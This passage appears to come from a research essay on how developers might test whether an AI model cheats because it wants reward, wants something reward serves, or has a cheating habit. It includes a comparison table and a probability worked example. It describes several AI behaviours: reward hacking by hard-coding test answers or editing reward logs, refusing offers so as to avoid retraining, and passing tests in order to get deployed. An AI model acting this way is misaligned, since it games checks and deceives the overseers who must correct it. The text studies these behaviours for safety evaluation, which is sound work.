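Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly promise a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An agent that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to train this tendency out of it, but an agent that needs to keep its influence has a reason to refuse. The same is true when the agent has an obvious chance to cheat.

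The table compares the honest test with three others that follow from the same reasoning. It assumes that the model understands the situation and believes what the testers tell it.

| What the testers do | The agent wants the score | The agent wants something the score serves | The agent has a habit of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what it believes the evaluator rewards | It follows the new preference | It follows the new preference while a high score is still useful | It mostly does what it did before |
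| Offer a high score for behaviour that would lead developers to retrain it | It accepts | It refuses if retraining threatens its goal | Its response depends on how much the offer resembles its training |
| Block its usual trick but leave an unfamiliar one | It looks for the new trick | It looks for the new trick if the risk is worthwhile | It tries the old trick or works normally |
| Convince it that scores no longer affect its future | It still tries to get a high score | It stops trying for a high score and pursues its goal | It still cheats when a task looks familiar |

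Højmark and colleagues ran a version of the test in the first row. Their results make it unlikely that the late snapshot of o3 was following only fixed habits, since it adopted preferences it had just learned about. But the test can't show whether the model valued the evaluator's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The honest test can distinguish these, though not with certainty. Suppose the three motives in the table are equally likely at first and all lead to cheating 90 percent of the time. Seeing the model cheat then leaves each at one-third. Now suppose that a model with the first motive accepts the offer in an honest test 90 percent of the time, one with the second 20 percent, and one with the third 30 percent. If the model accepts, the probability that it wants the score rises to

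$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.2+0.3} \approx 64\%$$

Wanting "the score" can mean several things. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an agent that wants a high number in the log files where developers record its rewards. As long as the agent can raise that number only by passing tests, training strengthens this motive. If it learns to edit the log files without affecting the rewards used in training, the editing won't strengthen the motive, but the agent still has a reason to do it. An agent that cares about the rewards used in training would leave the log files alone.

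A model may also cheat because it misunderstands what its developers want. If training penalizes it for not hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, it may come to believe that developers want hard-coded answers. Testers can convince it otherwise. A model that was trying to please its developers will then stop, but one that pursues reward will continue for as long as hard-coding is rewarded.

All these tests become harder as models get better at recognizing them. An agent that pursues reward may also act as if it were still in training after deployment, because its actions could earn reward only in training. Telling it that nobody is scoring it may therefore make no difference.

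The tests can also affect which motives survive. If developers retrain or discard every model that accepts the offer in an honest test, they remove those that openly prefer reward. The remaining models may have the intended motives, or they may have refused the offer in order to be deployed. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that repeated testing and retraining can favour the second kind if developers can't reliably identify them.
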